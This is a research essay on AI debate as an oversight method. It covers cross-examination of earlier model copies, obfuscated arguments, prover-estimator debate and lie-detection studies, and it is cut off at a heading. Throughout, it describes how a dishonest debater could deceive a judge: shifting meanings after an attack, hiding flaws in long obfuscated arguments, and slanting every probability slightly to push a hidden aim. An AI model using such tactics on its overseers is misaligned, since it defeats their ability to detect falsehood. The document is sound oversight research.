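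Showing the judge every reply would add a lot of reading, since ten replies of 200 characters come to 2,000 characters, eight times the length of a debater's whole argument in one round. A summary such as "nine replies include 5 and one does not" would be short, but someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. One commenter gave the example of "dog" and "canine", a difference that matters in some debates and not in others. Questions with fixed options would make the replies easy to count, but none of the options may be right. A simpler fix is to let the debater under questioning quote other replies from the same batch. An honest debater accused over one stray reply could then quote the nine that agree, and the judge would read the extra text only when there was a dispute.

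Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle variable answers differently, with a protocol for uncertain judgements in which a debater states a probability instead of a definite answer. In their example, an AI system reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study, and says there is a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters assess the study, and the system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. Because the system predicted some disagreement, one dissenting rater doesn't show that it was wrong. Similarly, a debater under cross-examination could say in advance how often its copies would give each meaning.

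As written, however, the protocol needs far too many samples to be practical. The number depends on *K*, which limits how far small changes in individual judgements can move the final answer. With *K* = 1, the debater's estimate must be within 1/600 of the measured share, and checking it takes roughly 20 million samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task, so they didn't need to make it small.

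A strict check of individual answers can still miss a small bias that runs through all of them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater in this protocol could shift every probability slightly in one direction and still win about as often. They worry about what the debater could convey this way while the verdict stays correct. In their example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater with a further aim chooses and slants its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance was to blame.

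Their remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds. The allowed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so a check on the average of 100 rounds is ten times stricter than a check on one. They prove that, when the debated claim is true, a debater that reports without bias still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough steady bias wins at most once in 150 debates. The judge has to do more work, and the result covers only debaters that report numerical probabilities. But it suggests that judges should look for a pattern across many replies rather than rely on a single odd one.

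### Versions for human players

Nobody can copy a human debater as they were earlier in a debate, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for such a copy. Both aim to give players the same incentives as real copies would.

In the first, the players go back and replay earlier rounds. Suppose Alice asks Bob what he meant in round two, and his answer isn't what she expected. The debate returns to round two, Bob confirms his answer, and they continue, with Alice free to attack something different. Once they finish a debate without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which has the same effect as both committing to their answers at the start.

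In this version, Bob knows exactly why Alice is asking, but that doesn't help him because she can choose her attack again after he answers. Replaying therefore stops a debater from choosing a meaning after seeing the attack, without relying on a copy's ignorance. The drawback is that a losing player can keep sending the debate back, so a debate could take exponentially long. The team relied on players to act in good faith and to talk to each other enough that they weren't constantly surprised. This is acceptable in an experiment about something else, but it cannot test whether the rule works against a player who will do anything to win.

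The second version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, on what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed what he meant by a statement to help his case, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads the debate and notes only up to that statement, and answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. If Bob did change his meaning, his answer should look suspiciously convenient next to his partner's.

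The team had not tested this version, and commenters on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues soon found problems with it. The most serious is that a baseless challenge succeeds half the time, because when Bob is honest and both answers are identical, Alice's partner can only guess. Suppose Alice is dishonest and expects to convince the judge only 20% of the time. If a wrong guess loses her the debate, challenging raises her chances to 50%. If a wrong guess carries no penalty, they rise to 60%, because she can still win the argument afterwards. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

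Barnes told Filan about a possible deterrent for a different part of the debate. A debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which claim to pursue next, and gets it back if it finds a real flaw. But a small deduction wouldn't discourage a debater who gains 30 percentage points by guessing.

Challenges can also leak information. Alice's partner reads the whole debate, so a team could call a challenge just to bring a second person up to date. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it first, leaving the honest team with none.

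One commenter suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question, which Bob and his partner would answer separately. Alice would win if their answers differed. This removes the coin toss, but the same commenter saw that Alice could ask a question so difficult that two honest people might well disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Another commenter noted that Bob and his partner could agree to say "yes" to everything. Reversing the question at random for one of them would defeat this plan, as long as they couldn't tell which version they had. Alice could also counter it by wording her question so that "yes" helped her case.

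The team's version for AI systems avoids the guessing and the leak, because no one has to bring a partner up to date. But questions with no clear answer are a problem there too, because an honest model's copies may disagree about them, and the opponent can choose to show the judge the reply that looks worst.

### A game without a stable solution

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination leaves the game with no equilibrium. This would undermine the original argument for debate, because Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters would be honest in every Nash equilibrium. If no equilibrium exists, that hope gives no basis for predicting what training will produce.

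The researchers explained the worry with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Two teams of two play each other, and all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must play the same move or they lose, but they can't agree on a move without the other team knowing it too. If a team always plays rock, the other team will predict it and play paper. If the teammates pick at random, they match only a third of the time. Every strategy therefore has a weakness that gives a team a reason to switch to another.

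If the honest debater can predict which meaning a dishonest debater will give, it can prepare an attack on that meaning. The dishonest debater therefore wants to be unpredictable, but all its copies must give the same meaning. An honest debater with a sound argument has less to fear from being predictable, because every part of its argument holds under the meaning it intended. Any resulting instability could therefore be confined to dishonest play, and would be harmless if honest play won anyway. But one model usually learns both roles in training, and Barnes and colleagues feared strange or unstable behaviour. They also worried that cross-examination might give dishonest debaters new ways to delay a debate or force a draw.

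### Questions to a debater who knows the whole debate

In most debate experiments that allow questions, the judge questions the live debaters. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debate as an unstructured dialogue between the debaters and the judge, which it presents as a departure from earlier work. The judge should settle a debate only when there is a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer, even if one side has been clearer and more cooperative.

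A live debater has read the whole debate so far, including the attack that prompted the question, and can choose a meaning that avoids the attack. If Ana quotes the log and the judge then asks Ben what he meant by "departed", he will say he meant the doors. The judge learns what Ben is willing to defend now, but not what he meant when he first used the word. If Ben did change his meaning, the judge has to catch it by comparing his answer with his earlier statements.

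A live exchange, however, lets the judge ask about whatever is confusing and follow up a vague answer immediately. In Barnes and colleagues' version, the opposing debater asks the questions, and a 200-character reply may leave the judge with more. The two methods can also draw on different people's knowledge. An honest debater who understands the physics knows which word has two meanings, while a judge may not suspect that "displacement" is ambiguous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition would allow both methods, with the judge questioning an earlier copy directly.

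### Missing evidence on judge accuracy

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they gave no figures for how often judges were right with or without it. In August 2020 Barnes invited outsiders to pilot the protocol as adversaries. She expected them to find flaws in the experimental set-up first. If the debate rules withstood testing, the team was considering involving more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins. A literature search found no accuracy figures from that work, and no controlled comparison by anyone else of judge accuracy with and without cross-examination.

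Khan and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they compared fixed transcripts with debates in which the judge could interact with the debaters. But those judges interacted with live debaters, so the comparison can't show what difference a copy's ignorance makes. More recent work hasn't shown this either. Carro and colleagues instructed their debaters to argue for three rounds, stay consistent with the statement they were defending and never concede it. The instructions did not mention questions to an earlier copy, so consistency depended on the debaters following the instructions and on the opponent pointing out any lapse.

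*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that more scrutiny would help. It compared ordinary debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments from both sides but neither side sees the other's. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other, or the judge gained little from reading the refutations. Cross-examination might do better because it gives the judge a quotation from the opponent's own copy, which is harder to dismiss than a rival's criticism. But that is a guess about how judges will react, and it needs to be tested.

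A good experiment would give the same debate questions and debaters to three groups of judges. One group would read debates that include cross-examination of an earlier copy, another would read debates where the live debater is asked the same things, and a third would read debates with extra argument of the same length. Comparing the first two groups would show whether it helps that the copy doesn't know what came later in the debate. The experimenters would also need to record how often an honest debater lost because of a stray reply, since average accuracy could rise even if dishonest debaters learned to look for stray replies.

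## False arguments that can be defended without changing answers

Premise (C) is that nobody can defend a false answer while keeping their answers consistent. Its best support comes from proofs in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. These proofs assume that debaters can find any flaw that exists. In practice, a dishonest debater can stick to one story without being caught, because neither side knows where the story is wrong.

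### What an ideal debate can settle

In the proofs, the judge is a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that this judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in the class PSPACE if two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

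Suppose a computation takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps, far too many for anyone to check, and the dishonest debater claims a false result. The debate could go like this:

1. The dishonest debater states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point.
2. The starting point is right and the result is wrong, so at least one half contains an error. The honest debater challenges that half.
3. The dishonest debater states the memory's contents at the middle of that half, and the honest debater chooses again.
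4. After 100 halvings a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

The dishonest debater can stay consistent here and still lose, because a false result requires a false step somewhere. So in an ideal debate, the dishonest debater has to either contradict itself or make a small false statement that the judge can recognise. This claim is weaker than premise (C), but it would be just as useful.

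The judge must be able to read the memory's contents. Barnes and colleagues considered a computation whose memory is longer than the whole transcript, so debaters can describe it only loosely. The dishonest debater can then interpret its description of the midpoint in whatever way helps it defend the half being challenged, as with the iceberg's displacement. There may be exponentially many interpretations, too many for the honest debater to rule out one by one.

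Cross-examination solves this problem in theory. The honest debater can take a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate and ask it about any single bit of the memory. The copy doesn't know which half is under attack, so it has to answer as if it had committed to the whole computation in advance. Once the debate reaches a single step, if the dishonest debater gives the same values as its copies, the judge will see that the step is wrong. If it gives different values, the honest debater will quote the copies to expose the mismatch. According to Barnes and colleagues, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

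Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved a related result in 1991 about multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions two powerful provers who cannot communicate. They showed that the verifier can check any problem in NEXP by comparing the provers' answers. In their setting, the provers are on the same side and the verifier chooses the questions, whereas in a debate an opponent chooses them.

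A single prover is enough for PSPACE if the task is a precisely defined calculation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this result fails when some steps require human judgement or looking something up, while the result for debate still holds. That is a good reason to have an opponent. But they also object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

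The results for ideal debate rest on these assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest one has to know which half of 2<sup>100</sup> steps contains the error.
- The debaters can predict each other's replies. Before choosing a half to attack, the honest one has to know what its opponent's copies would say.
- The judge checks the last small step without error.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

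Barnes and colleagues saw what happens without unlimited computing power in a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Elizabeth Barnes was playing both sides. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure:

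1. If no energy is lost, pressure is lower where the fluid flows faster.
2. This suggests that the pressure is higher in one of the pipes.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Therefore water squirts further from that pipe.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the dishonest side's argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw. Cross-examination would not have helped, because the dishonest side could answer every question about the argument the same way each time. Under the team's rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so this one would have stood. A judge might still have preferred the simpler perpetual motion argument, but the team wanted verdicts to depend on one small claim rather than a comparison of whole arguments.

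Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update* in December 2020. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument's few wrong steps are, and the argument is too long to search for them.

Barnes and colleagues had already described how to build such an argument from a counting problem. Suppose both debaters know exactly how many items in a very long list meet some condition. They can count short stretches of the list exactly, but only estimate longer ones. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. To support this, it splits the list in half, estimates the count for each half, and adds about 4 to each estimate so that they sum to the false total. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong, but its own estimates are too rough to show where the error is, so it has to choose a half at random. The dishonest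 debater then splits that half in the same way, adding about 2 to each part, and so on.

If the argument contains 8 errors, each random choice discards half of the remaining errors on average, leaving one after three halvings. After 20, the chance that the last stretch contains an error is 8/2<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 131,000. The dishonest debater never changes a figure, and the judge will almost always count the last stretch, find that debater's figure correct and give it the win. The honest debater would need about 91,000 such debates to have an even chance of exposing a single error.

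Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim. In the ferry debate, suppose that neither debater knows whether the harbour master was on duty that evening. Ben could argue:

1. The harbour master was on duty.
2. Either the harbour master was off duty or the ferry left on time.

Together these imply that the ferry left on time. It left late, so exactly one of them is false, but Ana can't tell which without knowing about the harbour master. Ben can defend each statement with two more of the same kind, using other facts that neither he nor Ana knows. After 20 rounds he has about a million statements, and only one is false. In a real debate he would make them sound more natural, for instance by saying that the ferry always leaves on time when the harbour master is there.

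### Why the judge can't simply distrust long arguments

Honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics questions, and in one set, each argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

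When the honest debater can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, it can only say that one exists somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps will rarely help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because the steps checked in the obfuscated argument will almost certainly be correct too. The judge will therefore reward obfuscation by accepting every unrefuted argument, but will punish honest debaters who make long arguments by accepting vague objections.

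Sometimes the honest debater can explain why its opponent's argument deserves less trust. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a large number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which claim is false, but can point out that factors are extremely hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. If a proof that a test for primes works contained errors, they should be much easier to find. Judges could learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one.

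In physics, however, the honest debater may distrust an argument only because experience suggests that this approach gets messy. That is hard to justify to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out an equally convincing argument that a layperson could check step by step.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. According to a reply to a commenter, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples therefore show that premise (C) can fail, but not how often a well-prepared opponent would fail to find the flaw. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tactics, such as ambiguity.

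The pair concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a supporting argument short enough to write out in full and check, possibly using random sampling. MA is believed to be far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this limit and proposed doubly-efficient debate, which is designed to save the judge's time. In the version with cross-examination, one debater writes out its argument step by step, and the other names a step it thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For an argument of *T* steps, an honest debater must do work roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. To train a model to write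 legal contracts, for example, people would need to check only a small, fixed number of sentences per contract.

This prevents obfuscation because the honest debater can check every step. In the counting example, the dishonest debater would have to give a figure for each of the 1,048,576 short stretches. The honest debater would count every stretch and show the judge a figure that is wrong. A computer can do this for a million stretches, but not for 2<sup>100</sup>. The method therefore works only when a debater can write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. An AI system may know some things for which no such argument exists.

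Barnes and Christiano pointed out that debate may be unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step. Both sides could write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. An advantage of doubly-efficient debate is that a real person decides the disputed step.

That person still has to judge the step correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for judgements that vary at random, but they leave open whether the method could work if people answer some of the questions wrongly. A judge who is wrong about how harbours record departures would still side with Ben, even if the debaters had carefully isolated the step. A dishonest debater who shares the judge's false beliefs would therefore not need to obfuscate. One commenter on *Debate update* doubted that real disagreements come down to steps everyone can assess, arguing that wrong beliefs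 come in sets that justify one another, so people with opposing worldviews will never agree on each step of a proof.

### Making the arguer find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to deal with obfuscation without making debaters write everything out. In earlier formats, the opponent had to find the flaw in an argument. Here, the side making the argument has to find a flaw in its opponent's estimates:

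1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement shows how far off Bob's probability was.

In each round, the rules compare Bob's new probabilities with his previous one. Alice is rewarded only for inconsistencies whose direction she correctly predicted.

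Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice gains very little because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

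Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If Alice's claim depends on all ten subclaims and all of them are true, Bob can still say that one of them must be false. He is then completely wrong about the main claim, but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. An honest Alice needs an argument in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability *ε* of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of coming out wrong. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies favour the drug. Overturning 10 of those 40 would remove the majority. If the 10 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain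 to fail, so *ρ* = 4 in the worst case. For a chain of *q* subclaims that must all be true, *ρ* = *q*.

With *d* rounds, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows in proportion to *ρ<sup>d</sup>*, so a smaller *ρ* means far fewer debates. For three rounds, *ρ<sup>d</sup>* is 64 if *ρ* is 4, but 1,000 for chains of ten subclaims and a million for chains of a hundred. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that mathematical proofs tend to be sensitive in this way, and suggest that debaters could submit those parts of an argument as proofs that software can verify.

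If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, she will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since their protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) accept the same trade-off in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. They add that the method isn't very useful if stability fails for a large share of the questions people care about.

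The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The error came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, and the new definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone.

Even with the correction, the theorem proves only that a good Bob exists, not that training will produce one. The proof uses a procedure that nobody could run because it requires the true answers. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the verdict on any particular question may be wrong.

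Prover-estimator debate requires less of the judge. The judge only has to answer a narrow question in the last round, and doesn't have to notice contradictions, because simple arithmetic shows whether Bob's estimates are inconsistent. The judge's answer must still be reliable, which Buhl and colleagues list as a separate assumption. The protocol also doesn't make premise (C) true, because Alice can still defend a false claim without changing any answers, though she should get a lower reward for doing so.

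Chen and colleagues show that a condition similar to stability can remove the need for an opponent. They consider tasks whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong. To pass off a false result, a single prover would have to misreport many judgements, and a random sample would probably include one. If at least 5% had to be wrong, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding an error. The protocol also has to confirm that the prover combined the judgements correctly. No such method works for every task, however. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier may have to check them all, and obfuscation does the most damage in long arguments of this kind.

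### A trial with small language models

Only experiments can show whether training would lead real models to behave as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Most of their results come from a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which played both roles, but they also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, and the prover to find the estimator's mistakes and reach correct answers.

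Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

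Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from training. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence can't show which it is. The models were very small and the debates were shallow. Larger versions did no better, but their training runs were still short, and the eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds. They also report in their abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

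Guan and Hou's set-up also differed from the theory in that the judge was more capable than the debaters. They used much stronger models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, to decide which claims were true. Even so, the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to whether the claims were correct. The estimator also learned directly from the judge's labels, whereas in the original protocol it loses whatever the prover gains.

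Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and they recommend getting the models to learn reliably before running such a test. So nobody has yet shown whether the protocol stops trained language models from winning with obfuscated arguments.

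## What a changed answer shows about honesty

Premise (D) is that a changed answer shows which debater is dishonest. This is at best a tendency, because honest people change their answers too, as Ana did about the fog. How much a judge can learn from a change depends on how much more often dishonest debaters change their answers than honest ones do.

### A judge with nothing else to go on

Imagine a judge who knows nothing about the subject and can't follow the arguments, but can look for changed answers. Let *d* be the chance that the dishonest debater changes an answer at some point in the debate, *h* the chance that the honest debater does, and *n* the chance that the judge notices a change. If the judge notices a change on one side only, that side loses. If the judge notices changes on both sides or on neither, a coin toss decides. The judge's accuracy is then:

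0.5 + *n*(*d* − *h*)/2

Suppose that *d* = 0.6, *h* = 0.2 and the judge notices every change, so *n* = 1. These numbers are only illustrative. If the two debaters' changes are independent, 100 debates will on average divide like this:

- In 48, only the dishonest debater changes an answer, and the judge is right.
- In 8, only the honest debater does, and the judge is wrong.
- In 44, both or neither do, and the coin toss is right in 22.

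The judge is right in 70 debates out of 100. A judge who notices only half of the changed answers is right in 60. Assuming that the two debaters change answers independently makes the debates easy to count, but the formula holds without that assumption, because when both debaters change answers, the judge has no reason to favour either.

| *d* | *h* | *n* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 70% |
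| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |

To reach the 90% bar that the team at OpenAI set, a judge who notices every changed answer needs *d*, the share of dishonest debaters who change an answer, to exceed *h*, the share of honest debaters who do, by 0.8. If the judge misses one change in five, reaching 90% requires every dishonest debater to change an answer and no honest debater to do so. If honest debaters change their answers more often than dishonest ones, the judge would do better by tossing a coin every time.

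Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help, because it raises both *d* and *h*. Suppose each question leads a dishonest debater to change an answer 10% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. After one question, the judge's accuracy is 52.5%. After ten questions, *d* is 0.65 and *h* is 0.40, so accuracy is about 63%. But after fifty, almost every debater, honest or not, has changed an answer, and accuracy falls back to about 54%. The judge should instead count the changes and rule against the side with more of them, which after fifty questions would be right roughly 83% of the time, as long as the changes are independent.

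These figures measure how accurate a judge can be using changed answers alone. Real judges also have the arguments and the evidence, so they could be more accurate. To know how much changed answers help in practice, we need realistic values for *d* and *h*. The nearest evidence comes from research on witnesses and suspects.

### How well people detect lies

People are poor at telling whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they mostly erred by believing people.

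The same formula applies to these figures if we count accusations of lying instead of noticed changes. The judges accused 47% of liars and 39% of truthful speakers, a gap of only 8 percentage points. Someone who assessed two debaters separately at these rates, and tossed a coin when both or neither seemed to be lying, would again be right 54% of the time.

Unlike these people, a debate judge can reread a transcript and hear from an opposing debater who wants to expose the lie. But questioning alone may not help an observer much. At McGill University, young adults tried to tell whether children were lying. They were right 49.4% of the time after ordinary questioning and 52.3% after cross-examination, which is about as good as guessing.

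### Liars who stick to their story

People treat changed answers as a sign of lying. According to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, inconsistency is the reason people most often give for disbelieving someone, and lawyers often use it to attack witnesses. According to the same paper, though, good liars may be more consistent than people telling the truth because they simply repeat what they said before.

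The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall developed this idea into the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. A liar who expects questions prepares a story and sticks to it. A truthful person usually doesn't prepare, and instead reconstructs the event from memory each time. Memory varies, so the truthful person leaves out some details and adds others.

Granhag and Strömwall compared liars and truth-tellers in several experiments. In one, people watched a staged violent incident and then gave three interviews over 11 days, with half of them lying to protect the culprits. The researchers found no direct contradictions in the statements they analysed. In another, pairs of people either had lunch together or pretended that they had, and each person gave two interviews, which produced only three contradictions in total. Because contradictions were so rare among both liars and truth-tellers,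 *d* and *h* are both close to zero, and a judge who relied on contradictions would be guessing almost every time.

Smaller changes were more common, but they weren't a consistent sign of lying. Liars added more new details in later interviews in the experiment with the violent incident, but truth-tellers added more in the lunch experiment. When 11-year-olds described a magic show twice, those who had seen it both left out and added more details than those who had only imagined it. A judge who had learned from the first experiment to distrust new details would have wrongly suspected the truth-tellers in the other two.

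Liars do worse when they have to answer questions they didn't prepare for. Aldert Vrij and colleagues repeated the lunch experiment and interviewed the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed with each other about as well as truthful ones on expected questions, such as what the two had done in the restaurant, but contradicted each other more when asked who had finished eating first. In a similar experiment, Leins and colleagues asked people to describe the layout of the restaurant and to draw it. The truth-tellers' drawings matched their descriptions better than the liars' did.

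These results are encouraging for cross-examination, because two copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other are a lot like two accomplices in separate rooms. A debater could ask copies of its opponent about details that a false story doesn't cover, or ask for the same fact in different ways. For example, Ana could ask one copy of Ben when the ferry left and another how long the passengers sat on board before it moved.

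The analogy is limited because two people who have to invent an answer on the spot may well invent different ones, whereas copies of the same model will often invent the same one. Even among people, unexpected questions produced only small to medium differences between liars and truth-tellers. Larger differences mostly came from more artificial experiments. In one by Walczyk and colleagues, people answered automated questions about themselves and their recent activities, either truthfully or falsely. The odds of a consistent answer were ten times higher for truth-tellers than for liars who hadn't rehearsed, and eight times higher than for liars who had.

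### Holding back the evidence

An interviewer can also make lies easier to detect by waiting to reveal the evidence. Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, trained 41 police recruits to do this and left another 41 untrained. The recruits then interviewed suspects in a staged theft. The trained recruits were right 85% of the time about whether a suspect was lying, compared with 56% for the untrained ones.

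An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows why the timing matters. Some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop, and others only moved the briefcase while looking for a film. Both groups could have left fingerprints on it. An innocent person has no reason to hide that they touched the briefcase. A guilty person who doesn't know about the fingerprints may deny touching it, but one who knows can make up an innocent explanation. In the experiment with the recruits, the trained interviewers' questions led liars to contradict the evidence more often but had no significant effect on truth-tellers. In the formula's terms, the training raised *d* without raising *h*, although these contradictions were with outside evidence rather than with the suspect's own earlier words.

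Debaters can use this tactic too. Before Ana quotes the log's line about twenty past nine, she should ask Ben when the ferry left the quay. If he says nine o'clock, the log contradicts him. If he gives the true time, he has lost most of his case. If she thinks of the question only after quoting the line, she can ask a copy of Ben from before she quoted it.

But the suspects didn't know what evidence the police had, whereas Ben and his copies have read the log. The tactic should therefore work less well in debates where both sides have the same material, as they do in most experiments with an information gap. It should work better when the material is too long for Ben to know which parts Ana will use. The improvement from 56% to 85% is large, but the tactic needs to be tested in debates before we can expect a similar improvement there.

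### Truthful witnesses who change their answers

*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews research on child witnesses that gives good reason to doubt lawyers' traditional argument that cross-examination is harmless to an honest witness. In an experiment by Zajac and Hayne, children aged 5 and 6 went on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them four yes-or-no questions about it. After another eight months, the children watched a recording of this interview, and a cross-examiner tried to talk them out of every answer, whether it was right or wrong. If a child remembered trying on handcuffs, for instance, the cross-examiner might claim that someone had told the child to say so.

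Eighty-five percent of these children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all their answers. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to fix a mistake. Their accuracy under cross-examination was no better than guessing, even among those whose original answers had all been right. Children aged 9 and 10 did better and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

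The children seem to have changed their answers because of pressure from the questioner. They hadn't necessarily forgotten what had happened or come to believe something else. In a later experiment, a different adult asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. In another experiment, some children answered the original questions a second time instead of being cross-examined. Their accuracy also fell, but the drop was several times smaller, so most of the drop under cross-examination came from the style of questioning.

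Adults also change their answers under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, the students were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who had been told that changes to their testimony on four points would help the client. Of the students, 73% changed at least one of the four answers, and they abandoned correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

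If honest debaters changed their answers this often, *h* would be 0.73. A judge who relied on changed answers could be right at most 63.5% of the time, and only if every dishonest debater changed an answer and the judge noticed every change. Real debaters should do better than these witnesses, because they can check the source material instead of having to remember it for weeks. But a dishonest debater, like the barrister, has an incentive to get the other side to change an answer, whether or not it was right.

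A changed answer is only weak evidence that the original was wrong. At the University of Warwick, 151 adults followed a mock crime told in pictures and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. A few days later they answered 20 more about the same details, most of them in the style of a cross-examination. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. But they had started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so 724 of the 1,093 answers they changed had been right. An original answer had about a 77% chance of being right, and one that was later changed still had a 66% chance.

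The same experiment suggests a way to protect honest debaters. People made more mistakes when questions contained "not" once or twice. Many probably remembered the detail but were confused about whether to say yes or no. Leading questions, which suggest an answer, did not increase mistakes in this experiment, although they have in others. A debate rule could require plain questions and let the debater explain a yes or no. This would lower *h* by removing changes that come only from confusing wording, and make it harder for a dishonest debater to cause such changes on purpose.

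### Language models that give way

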